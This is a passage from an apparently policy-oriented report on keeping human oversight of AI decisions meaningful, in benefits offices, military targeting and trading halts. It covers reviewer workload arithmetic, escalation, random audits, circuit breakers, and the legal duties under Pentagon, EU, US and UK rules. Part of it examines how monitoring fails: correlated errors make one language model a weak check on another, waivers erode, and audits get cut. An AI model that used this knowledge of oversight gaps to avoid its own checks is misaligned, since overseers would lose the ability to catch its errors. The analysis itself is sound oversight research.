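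Managers could ruin such a scheme by using the results to discipline reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to whatever number their employer tracks. If that number is minutes per file, they will leave files open. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding good oversight, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. These measures protect what Sterz and colleagues call a reviewer's fitting intentions.

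How free reviewers feel to object may also depend on the consequences of the objection. One participant in the workshops by Faas and colleagues looked for answers that the AI had given full marks, and felt bad because every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found the experience more pleasant. Reviewers may therefore search harder for some errors than for others, even if nobody punishes them for objecting.

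### When is the extra time worth it?

The main objection to this friction is that it takes time and people dislike it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them, and that difference was not statistically significant. However, people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that chooses its software by user satisfaction may choose badly.

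A reviewer in a hurry can also get round friction by entering any first answer to make the AI's appear, or by pasting the same reason into every case. Forcing may also work less well for people who don't enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

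The usual reply is to reserve friction for cases that are uncertain or irreversible. Adding 14 seconds to each of the agency's 3,000 cases would take almost 12 of its 60 review hours, while adding them to only a tenth of the cases would take just over one. An exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues supports this selective approach. Among the half of participants who followed poor advice most often, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but on easy puzzles it only slowed them down. The other half gained little on either kind. The researchers compared these small groups after the fact, so the result needs a proper test.

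*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system for medication instructions that a language model writes for patients. Software compares each text with the prescription and checks that it is readable. If the text contradicts the prescribed dose or omits a safety warning, the software sends it to a human reviewer, who must approve it or request changes and record why. All other texts go out without individual review. Jerry and colleagues have built the system but report no user study.

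Conklin and colleagues would also adjust the depth of review to how busy the person is. On their submarine, more than 15 nearby contacts or three manoeuvres within an hour would count as a high load. The sailor would then see only the riskiest alerts, each reduced to its most doubtful step. When outside connections make an intrusion more likely, the system would show more alerts again. It would keep a record of everything it had hidden and regularly send the sailor a sample to review. However, the software would select what the sailor doesn't see, and Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested their load estimates against anyone's performance.

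Researchers have tested very few of these features under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues tested the order of advice with a timer, and *Don't blame me* tested the number of options with a seven-second limit. Buçinca and colleagues let participants take as long as they liked. All of these studies used simulated tasks, where delay could not hurt anyone. In a real emergency, the length of the delay determines which features are usable. A Patriot crew with one minute might be able to take 14 seconds to form its own view, but could hardly wait 30 seconds.

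Selective friction also depends on choosing the right cases to slow down. A trigger based on low confidence will miss mistakes the system makes with high confidence, such as the stale barracks entry. Slowing down irreversible decisions will catch that entry, but also every other target on the list, because no strike can be undone. A benefits office can reserve its slow procedure for the few decisions that would make someone lose their home. If a targeting staff applied the same rule to 1,000 targets and spent three minutes on each instead of one, the review would take 33 more hours of work, and the staff would have to find more reviewers, start the strikes later or strike fewer targets.

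## What guardrails can an institution build around the decision?

An institution that can't give every case enough time has to choose which cases get it. Otherwise, a missing form gets the same few seconds as a decision about a family's rent. The Cipher Brief piece argues that the value of a human reviewer almost always depends on the situation, and asks how to decide which situations justify letting a machine act alone. That depends largely on whether someone can undo the decision, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time there really is to decide.

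Once an institution has sorted its decisions this way, it can automate a decision, have a person review it first, or make it without the software. Automating here means the system acts without prior approval and people check a sample afterwards.

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Real decision window | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a claimant for a missing payslip | Yes | Small | Weeks | Automate |
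| Disconnect a computer that may be infected | Yes | Usually small | Seconds | Automate |
| Shoot down an incoming rocket | No | Small, if aircraft can't trigger it | Seconds | Automate within strict limits |
| Suspend housing benefit | For a while | Loss of a home | Days | Review |
| Strike a building | No | Deaths | Hours or longer | Review |
| Launch nuclear weapons | No | Catastrophic | Minutes | Withhold |

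Many decisions are reversible only for a while. An office can easily restore a tenant's suspended payment before her rent is due, but if she misses the rent and loses her flat, a later refund won't get it back. To reverse a mistake, the office has to discover it in time. Institutions should also check whether they set the decision deadline themselves, because if they did, they can move it.

The hardest decisions are irreversible, severe and too fast for anyone to check, so an approval button is useless for them. A system that shoots down rockets can run by itself if its limits stop it from firing at aircraft. The Patriot missile system's criteria failed to do this in Iraq. Limits of this kind would not make a mistaken nuclear launch tolerable.

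An institution can withhold a decision from AI by default and allow exceptions later. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US Congress choose certain high-risk government activities and prohibit AI in them by default. To lift the prohibition, the president would have to submit a detailed plan that describes the system, its guardrails and its permitted uses, and Congress would have to approve it. An agency's board could adopt the same procedure. It would then decide whether to allow the system before an emergency, and whoever wants to use the system would have to make the case for it.

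### Where should ten reviewers look?

Sorting also helps within a single type of decision. The imaginary agency from earlier sections receives 3,000 recommendations a day, 60 of them wrong, and its ten reviewers have 60 hours between them, enough to spend 12 minutes on each of 300 cases. Suppose the agency ranks all the cases by risk, the riskiest 300 contain 70% of the errors, and careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors they examine. The reviewers then catch about 38 of the 42 errors in those 300 cases and miss 4. Another 18 errors are in the 2,700 cases nobody opens, so about 22 errors get through, compared with 36 when the reviewers spend 72 seconds on every case.

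The result depends on the ranking because, as in the earlier calculation, if the cases the agency picks contain fewer than 27 of the 60 errors, it would do better to rush through everything. The agency should rank cases by harm as well as by the chance of a mistake. A 2% chance of wrongly taking someone's home deserves more time than a 10% chance of sending a letter to the wrong department. Any decision that is both severe and hard to undo should get a review whatever its rank, and if there are more than 300 of those a day, the agency has to slow down or hire more reviewers.

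Of the 22 errors that get through, 18 are in cases the reviewers never opened, so their records don't show them. If a data fault doubled that number next month, the agency wouldn't notice. It therefore needs random audits of the unopened cases. Thirty audits a day, at 12 minutes each, would take six of the reviewers' 60 hours. The reviewers could free that time by skipping the 30 least risky of their 300 cases, which would let through at most about four more errors a day. The auditors would find an error only about once every six working days, but in a month of 600 audits they would find about four if the error rate among unopened cases was still 0.7%, and about 27 if it had risen to 5%.

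### Limits, escalation and silence

A cap limits how much the software can do before someone has to review its work. A rule that halted the system at twice the usual weekly volume would have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme almost immediately, which sent as many notices in a week as officers used to check in a year. But the welfare department wanted the extra volume and would probably have raised the cap, so someone outside the programme has to control it.

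Institutions also need to define when a case goes to a more senior person. Useful triggers are facts that software can check, for example that a key entry is more than two years old, that two sources disagree, or that a suspension would affect children. Each trigger needs a named recipient and a time limit. Escalation also uses review capacity. If the ten reviewers escalate 30 of their 300 cases to one senior colleague who has six hours, that colleague can spend 12 minutes on each. If they escalate 60, the time falls to six minutes.

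Somebody must also decide beforehand what happens if nobody responds. In general, the default should be the outcome that does less harm if it is wrong and is easier to reverse. For example, a benefit payment continues, a military strike waits, and a suspicious computer stays disconnected. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a 2018 case in Arizona in which a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but could not work out whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone. A rule that made the car brake whenever it was unsure and got no response might have saved the woman, though it would also have caused some needless stops.

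An agency should record every unanswered escalation, because a growing number means it has too few people for its caseload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that runs from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effects. For a targeting cell, that record should include the candidates the software discarded, to guard against Talbert's triage trap, a problem that a Royal Australian Air Force learning page also warns about. Auditors could draw part of their random sample from the discarded candidates to find out how often the software had removed the right one.

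### Why two checks can fail together

The obvious remedy for errors that pass one check is a second check. If each check misses 20% of errors and they fail independently, together they miss only 4%. But checks that share a weakness do much worse. Let *q* be the share of errors that each check misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Then

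share that both miss = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If each check misses 20% of errors (*q*), both miss 4% when the correlation between their misses (*ρ*) is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. Suppose an analyst and a lawyer each review a target file and each miss 20 errors in 100, of which 18 come from outdated entries in a database they both rely on. Those 18 will pass however carefully they work. An institution can catch more errors by giving the second reviewer a different source, such as the ground radar Petrov had, than by adding another signature to the same file. The second reviewer should also reach a conclusion before seeing the first one's.

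If an agency that is short of reviewers has a second AI system check the first, the check may miss errors, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves.

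Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a vote. They had language models judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted answers. Five openly available models, each run with two kinds of prompt, served as ten judges, and the errors of these judges had an average correlation of 0.21. For *n* judges, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of statistical information is

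*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

which is about 3.5 for these ten. Three leading models from different companies were individually much better, at 91 to 93% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

A second AI model catches fewer of the first one's errors when both tend to be wrong on the same cases. If each model is wrong in 8% of cases, and the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in about 4.8% of cases. With independent errors, the figure would be about 0.6%, so an agency that assumed independence would let through more than seven times as many errors as it expected. A second model is still worth having if it is cheap, because it would catch about 40% of the first one's errors.

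Choosing models that differ more helps, within limits. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open models. On one set of questions, adding five open models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best models alone reached 93.3%, so adding weaker models can make a vote less accurate even when their errors are nearly uncorrelated with those of the better models. An agency could avoid this by having a person handle the cases where the models disagree.

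Even a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and two decision models from different vendors score work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so combining the two types gained little. Some of these errors may instead reflect disagreement among the human raters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will increasingly miss the same errors, just as the remaining errors become harder for people to see.

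These results come from exam questions, comparisons of responses and scoring tasks, so the correlations for fraud flags or targets could be higher or lower. But even very different models will share the same mistakes if they read the same outdated file. Software that compares old and new satellite images adds evidence the file lacks, so it is a better second check on a target than another model that reads the file.

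### A five-second minimum for lethal decisions

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships when the decision is not time-critical. Defences against munitions already in flight would be exempt, including the Trophy and Iron Fist systems, which stop anti-tank rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could also waive the rule for operational reasons.

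The number is a compromise between findings from other settings. People who take back control of an automated car need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. In studies of combat identification, identification was much less effective when position updates arrived around ten seconds late. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats this as a sign that longer waits have drawbacks.

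Anyone can verify a fixed delay in a log, unlike the Pentagon's current requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rule would add only 83 minutes of waiting for 1,000 targets if one person took them in turn. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that an adversary without such a delay would have an advantage, but points out that fast American systems such as Aegis already leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

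The evidence supports five seconds as a bare minimum for noticing what is happening, but not as enough time to judge a target, because an analyst looking at a roof can't see whether the building is a school the way a driver who looks up can see danger on the road. The finding about ten-second delays concerns old data, so it is a reason to keep positions up to date but is little help in deciding how long a person should think. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. The British inquiry described earlier put the Patriot crew's decision time at about a minute. By either account, the crew had more than five seconds and still got it wrong. The group accepts that its rule would not have solved that problem but says it could make a solution possible.

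The rule could easily become a formality. The reported 20-second approvals with Lavender took four times as long as it requires. If 20 recommendations appear at once and all their clocks start together, a reviewer could approve the whole batch after five seconds, an average of a quarter of a second for each. The clock should therefore start when a person opens a case, and run for one case at a time. Even then, the time won't help a reviewer who isn't looking, just as 5.6 seconds didn't help the driver in Arizona.

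Americans for Responsible Innovation calls five seconds a minimum and would let services require longer when a decision is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. But every lethal strike is hard to reverse. For targets that are expected to stay in place, the minimum should depend on how long the reviewer's work takes. If comparing a recent image with the file takes ten minutes, the minimum should be ten minutes. The waiver is also hard to justify, because the rule already covers only decisions that are not time-critical, and a five-second delay should never matter for those. If commanders often needed a waiver, someone would have misclassified urgent decisions as not time-critical.

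### What stock exchanges do when prices collapse

After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in a day, American stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers that automatically halt all trading. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide by the US market regulator, gives the current thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a set band and stays there for 15 seconds.

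The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, advised by trading firms and banks, so its members were judging rules that they had written or worked under. On three of the four days, the index closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. That doesn't prove the halts failed, since they are meant to give people time to think and some price falls are justified. But nobody knows what would have happened on those days without them.

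Critics worry about a magnet effect, where traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so bring it on. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model that predicts this, because investors don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell. In S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, they found that prices swung more and trading increased as the market approached a threshold, as the model predicts. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reached the opposite conclusion from the four halts of March 2020. It found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before a halt and that returns stabilised afterwards. Neither study refutes the other, because the first examines how markets behave at any distance from a threshold and the second examines four rare events.

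There is more agreement that a badly chosen threshold does harm. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that a threshold should reflect how much a market normally moves, and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorder as well as price falls.

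An agency can follow the same advice in deciding when to stop its software. Suppose the auditors check 30 unopened cases a day. If they halt automatic decisions as soon as they find one error, they will halt a normally working system about every six days. If they wait for two errors on the same day, they will do so only about once in 70 days. If a fault raised the error rate among unopened cases to 10%, the two-error rule would still lead them to stop the system on the first day about three times out of four.

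A breaker reacts to sudden changes, so the single wrong entry for the school in Minab would not have tripped one. Breakers may also cause something like the magnet effect in offices. If managers know that a weekly cap is about to stop the software, they may push their weakest cases through first, and auditors may hesitate to report a second error for fear of the disruption. Stopping also has to be safe. A benefits office can pause suspensions for a day and keep paying, but an air-defence battery that switches itself off during a raid leaves people unprotected.

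Exchanges rehearse their halts. While preparing for a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a full shutdown, and they agreed on a common procedure the next year. The working group also recommended annual tests for important trading firms, and a separate organisation to calculate the S&P 500 independently, so that a computing failure could not disable the trigger. The second calculation would still be wrong if it used incorrect share prices. An agency could likewise hold a yearly drill in which it switches its software off, covering who may restart it and how staff handle cases in the meantime.

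### Fixed limits or a leash?

These are all deliberate rules. *Guardrails* (Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for all the outside influences on a decision, including the information people have, social norms, laws and technology. By that definition, a commander's habit of praising officers for the number of targets they approve is also a guardrail, and it may well influence decisions more than a five-second rule. An institution that adds rules should therefore also check which of its existing habits work against them.

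Coglianese and Crum think guardrails are the wrong approach to AI regulation. By "guardrails" they mean fixed rules that prescribe or forbid particular designs, uses or results, including some of what this report calls restrictions. Regulators who write such rules have to know in advance what will go wrong, which is difficult with a technology that has so many uses and changes so quickly. For example, a system that follows a rule against using race as a variable may still discriminate, because it can learn from postcodes instead.

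Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", meaning rules that require a company to manage its own risks. The company must identify what could go wrong, plan against it, monitor the results and revise the plan, and outsiders may audit its work. To decide which companies need such rules, the two suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would be subject to risk regulation, and what the worst outcome could be. As evidence that such rules have worked elsewhere, they cite lower toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety planning became mandatory.

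Coglianese and Crum's main criticism of physical guardrails is that they protect people without human attention, and so give the impression that nobody needs to stay vigilant. But protection that needs no attention is an advantage when someone has to decide in seconds. A reviewer with 72 seconds can't reconsider the agency's risk plan, but a cap on suspensions protects claimants even if she is exhausted. A leash works only if someone has time to supervise. Fixed limits therefore suit the rush, and a leash suits the period afterwards, when auditors and managers can check whether the limits are still appropriate. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators can combine the two where a risk and its remedy are well understood. Their article is about companies and regulators, but a ministry could supervise its benefits offices in the same way.

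### How guardrails decay

A guardrail can remain official policy long after it has stopped protecting anyone. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing outside oversight, companies may "go through the motions" when they produce risk plans.

Waivers can become routine because most of them do no visible harm. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a commander who skips reviewing ten of them has about a four in five chance of encountering no error, and will then feel safer skipping the next ten. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike may have had this experience, although nothing public confirms it. An institution can counter this by making each waiver expire after a day, requiring a written reason, and sending a copy to someone outside the chain of command. If staff waive a rule in a tenth of cases, the institution should change the rule or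 find out why people can't follow it.

A fixed threshold can become outdated as conditions change. In the late 1990s, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading when the Dow fell by 350 points, and for longer when it fell by 550. But the index had risen to about 9,000, so a 350-point fall was only 4%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*, the limits now halted trading too quickly and risked starting a panic. The SEC approved new thresholds of roughly 10%, 20% and 30%, and later announced that today's lower percentages would replace them in 2013.

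The same thing could happen at the agency even if its review rule stays the same and everyone follows it. Suppose the rule is to review the riskiest 300 cases a day, and the caseload doubles to 6,000, with 120 errors. The 300 are now only 5% of all cases. If they contain half of the errors, reviewers will catch 54 and 66 will get through, three times as many as before.

Audits are an easy place to cut a budget because they find very few errors when the software is working well. At the agency, auditors report about one error every six days. If a manager reduced the audits from 30 a day to five, nothing would seem different. But if a fault then raised the error rate among unopened cases to 10%, the chance of finding two errors on the first day, which would stop the software, would be about 7% instead of 77%. US Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk in a similar way before the Minab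 strike. An institution could make such cuts harder by limiting the number of automatic decisions allowed per audit, to 90 in this example. A manager who wanted only five audits a day would then have to limit the software to 450 automatic decisions a day instead of 2,700.

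## What do current rules require of the human overseer?

Most current laws and policies on AI require a person who can step in, and describe that person's powers, training and responsibility. Almost none limits how many cases the person has to review or sets a minimum time for each. For example, a manager who cut the agency's audits from 30 a day to five would break an internal rule, but probably no law.

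### The Pentagon's rule covers weapons, not target lists

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, binds the US armed forces. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, people must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways.

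The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. It sets no minimum time for the operator to judge a target. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, except for some defences against attacks that leave little time to react. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can also waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A measure listed by AGORA provides for Congress to be told of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and how long it is expected to last.

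Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets. They write that policymakers have paid little attention to such software because policymakers presume it preserves human judgement as long as a person gives the order. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon blurs this boundary, because it includes functions such as pointing out and ranking potential targets for an operator. But these count only as functions of a weapon system, and Maven is separate software that serves many weapons. In the Minab strike, the error was in the target file, and the directive could at most have governed the missile.

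Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The extended version would name one accountable person for each engagement, require a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare", and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. The last proposal needs a staffing figure, which they do not give. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a target passes through four stages, 1,000 targets require 667 hours of review. A headquarters that had to comply without more staff would collect four hurried approvals for each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap in coverage, but the directive would still not define "appropriate" numerically.

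### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims for an "AI-first" force. It calls for deploying new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In April, the military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This wording overlooks the problem examined in the experiments, which is that people show automation bias while they are overseeing the system. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational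 decisions.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and orders a training curriculum. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not address the time or workload of the people who do so. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive seems to have been made public.

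Congress has come closer to spelling out what "appropriate" means. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June that would require:

- supervision by human operators and a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
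- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Other commands could have learned from a near-miss register how an AI-written report about a Chinese ship almost led to a boarding. The target records would be more useful if they also showed how long each reviewer had the file open, but nothing on this list requires that or limits a reviewer's caseload. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work under realistic conditions, although the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

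Several senators introduced rival bills in the same weeks. One is the HALO Act by Adam Schiff, who wants lethal decisions to remain under meaningful human control (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*).

All of these bills preceded the best-known hearing on the subject, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held on 16 September. Witnesses there told members of Congress that human approval may not amount to control, as *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports. The commission cannot advance legislation. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño,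 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong rules in the final defence bill. Congress still had to negotiate that bill in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain.

### What armed forces owe under international rules

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States initiated and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support systems. It calls on these states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and its only remedy for automation bias is training. Even a well-trained reviewer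 of the Minab target would have had an outdated file and no older image for comparison.

America's allies use similar language. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A commander could not tell from either phrase whether 20 seconds is enough.

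The law of war is binding, and it comes closest to requiring that people have time to decide. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it isn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts duties of precaution and proportionality.

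States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a Patriot crew with one minute is required to check less than a planner with three days. It is less clear whether a commander can use time pressure as an excuse if he created it. I think the text better supports the reading that this is a weak defence, because the duty applies to those who plan an attack as well as to whoever gives the final approval, and a planner can leave an unchecked building off the first day's list. The commander can still argue that surprise requires a large opening attack. Courts have rarely had the chance to rule on this defence.

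The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Software can estimate casualties, but no formula converts lives into military advantage. The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and relies on their common sense and good faith. They have to make this judgement for each attack, so a headquarters that approves 1,000 targets in a day has to make 1,000 separate judgements, even if the files look similar.

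### What European law requires of public bodies

Apart from the uses it bans, the EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and binds both the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Software that helps an authority grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits is on the high-risk list, so the housing benefit office would have to comply. Article 14 requires suppliers to design a system so that its overseers can:

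- understand its capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". This phrase is the closest the Act comes to a rule on workload, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that support includes enough time.

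Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, and these are among the authorities most likely to use such systems.

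The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties for high-risk AI are not yet in force. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, most of them begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A caseworker who reviews fraud flags today therefore can't rely on Article 14.

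Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

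In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person at the end of an automated process. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how it had scored her. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been responsible under Article 22, because one had calculated the score and the other had refused the loan.

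The ruling concerned two separate companies, so courts may apply it differently to an office that uses its own software. Such an office would still have to show that its reviewers influence decisions. In a 2023 case about drivers who had lost access to Uber's app, an Amsterdam appeal court found that the company's human review was little more than symbolic.

### American and British rules for government

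M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, sets minimum requirements for civilian agencies in the United States. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must test it, train the people who operate it, offer affected people a way to appeal, and, where practicable, ensure suitable human oversight. An agency can waive these practices if they would unacceptably impede critical operations, and an official with a long backlog could try to use that clause.

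The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, revised its AI directive in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that staff still may not rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But the department now requires human oversight only for high-impact uses, where the output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. The previous version required oversight of AI used for significant decisions whether or not its output was a principal basis. The change gives managers a reason to claim that officers treat an AI score as one minor factor among many, because the duty to oversee it would then disappear, even if officers almost always followed the score.

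The department's chief AI officer can also waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule" (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). He objects that waivers need no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

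Britain changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". An agency may make such decisions using most kinds of personal data if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The government's AI Playbook, guidance for officials, calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Neither text specifies how long meaningful involvement takes, though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

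### Seventy-two seconds under each rule

The imaginary agency with 3,000 recommendations a day has ten reviewers, who get 72 seconds per case and catch 24 of the 60 daily errors. The table applies the duties to these reviewers. Its last two rows treat the recommendations as planned strikes.

| Duty | Met on paper by | In substance, at 72 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override (AI Act) | A button | Partly: she can press it, but often can't tell when she should |
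| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | A training course | Partly: she knows the danger but can't open more files |
| Power to stop the system (AI Act) | A stop procedure | Yes, if someone monitors error rates |
| Not "solely" automated (GDPR) | A person approves each case | Doubtful |
| Appropriate human judgement (Directive 3000.09) | An authorised operator approves | Unclear, as no one has defined "appropriate" |
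| Everything feasible to verify (law of war) | A record that someone checked the file | No, if there was time for a longer check |

The hurried reviewers have some power. They can stop a faulty system without examining every file carefully, and 72 seconds may be enough to deal with a missing payslip. The duties fail where reviewers must know the facts of a case to use a power well. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these rules mostly secure causal power and leave it to the employer to provide epistemic access.

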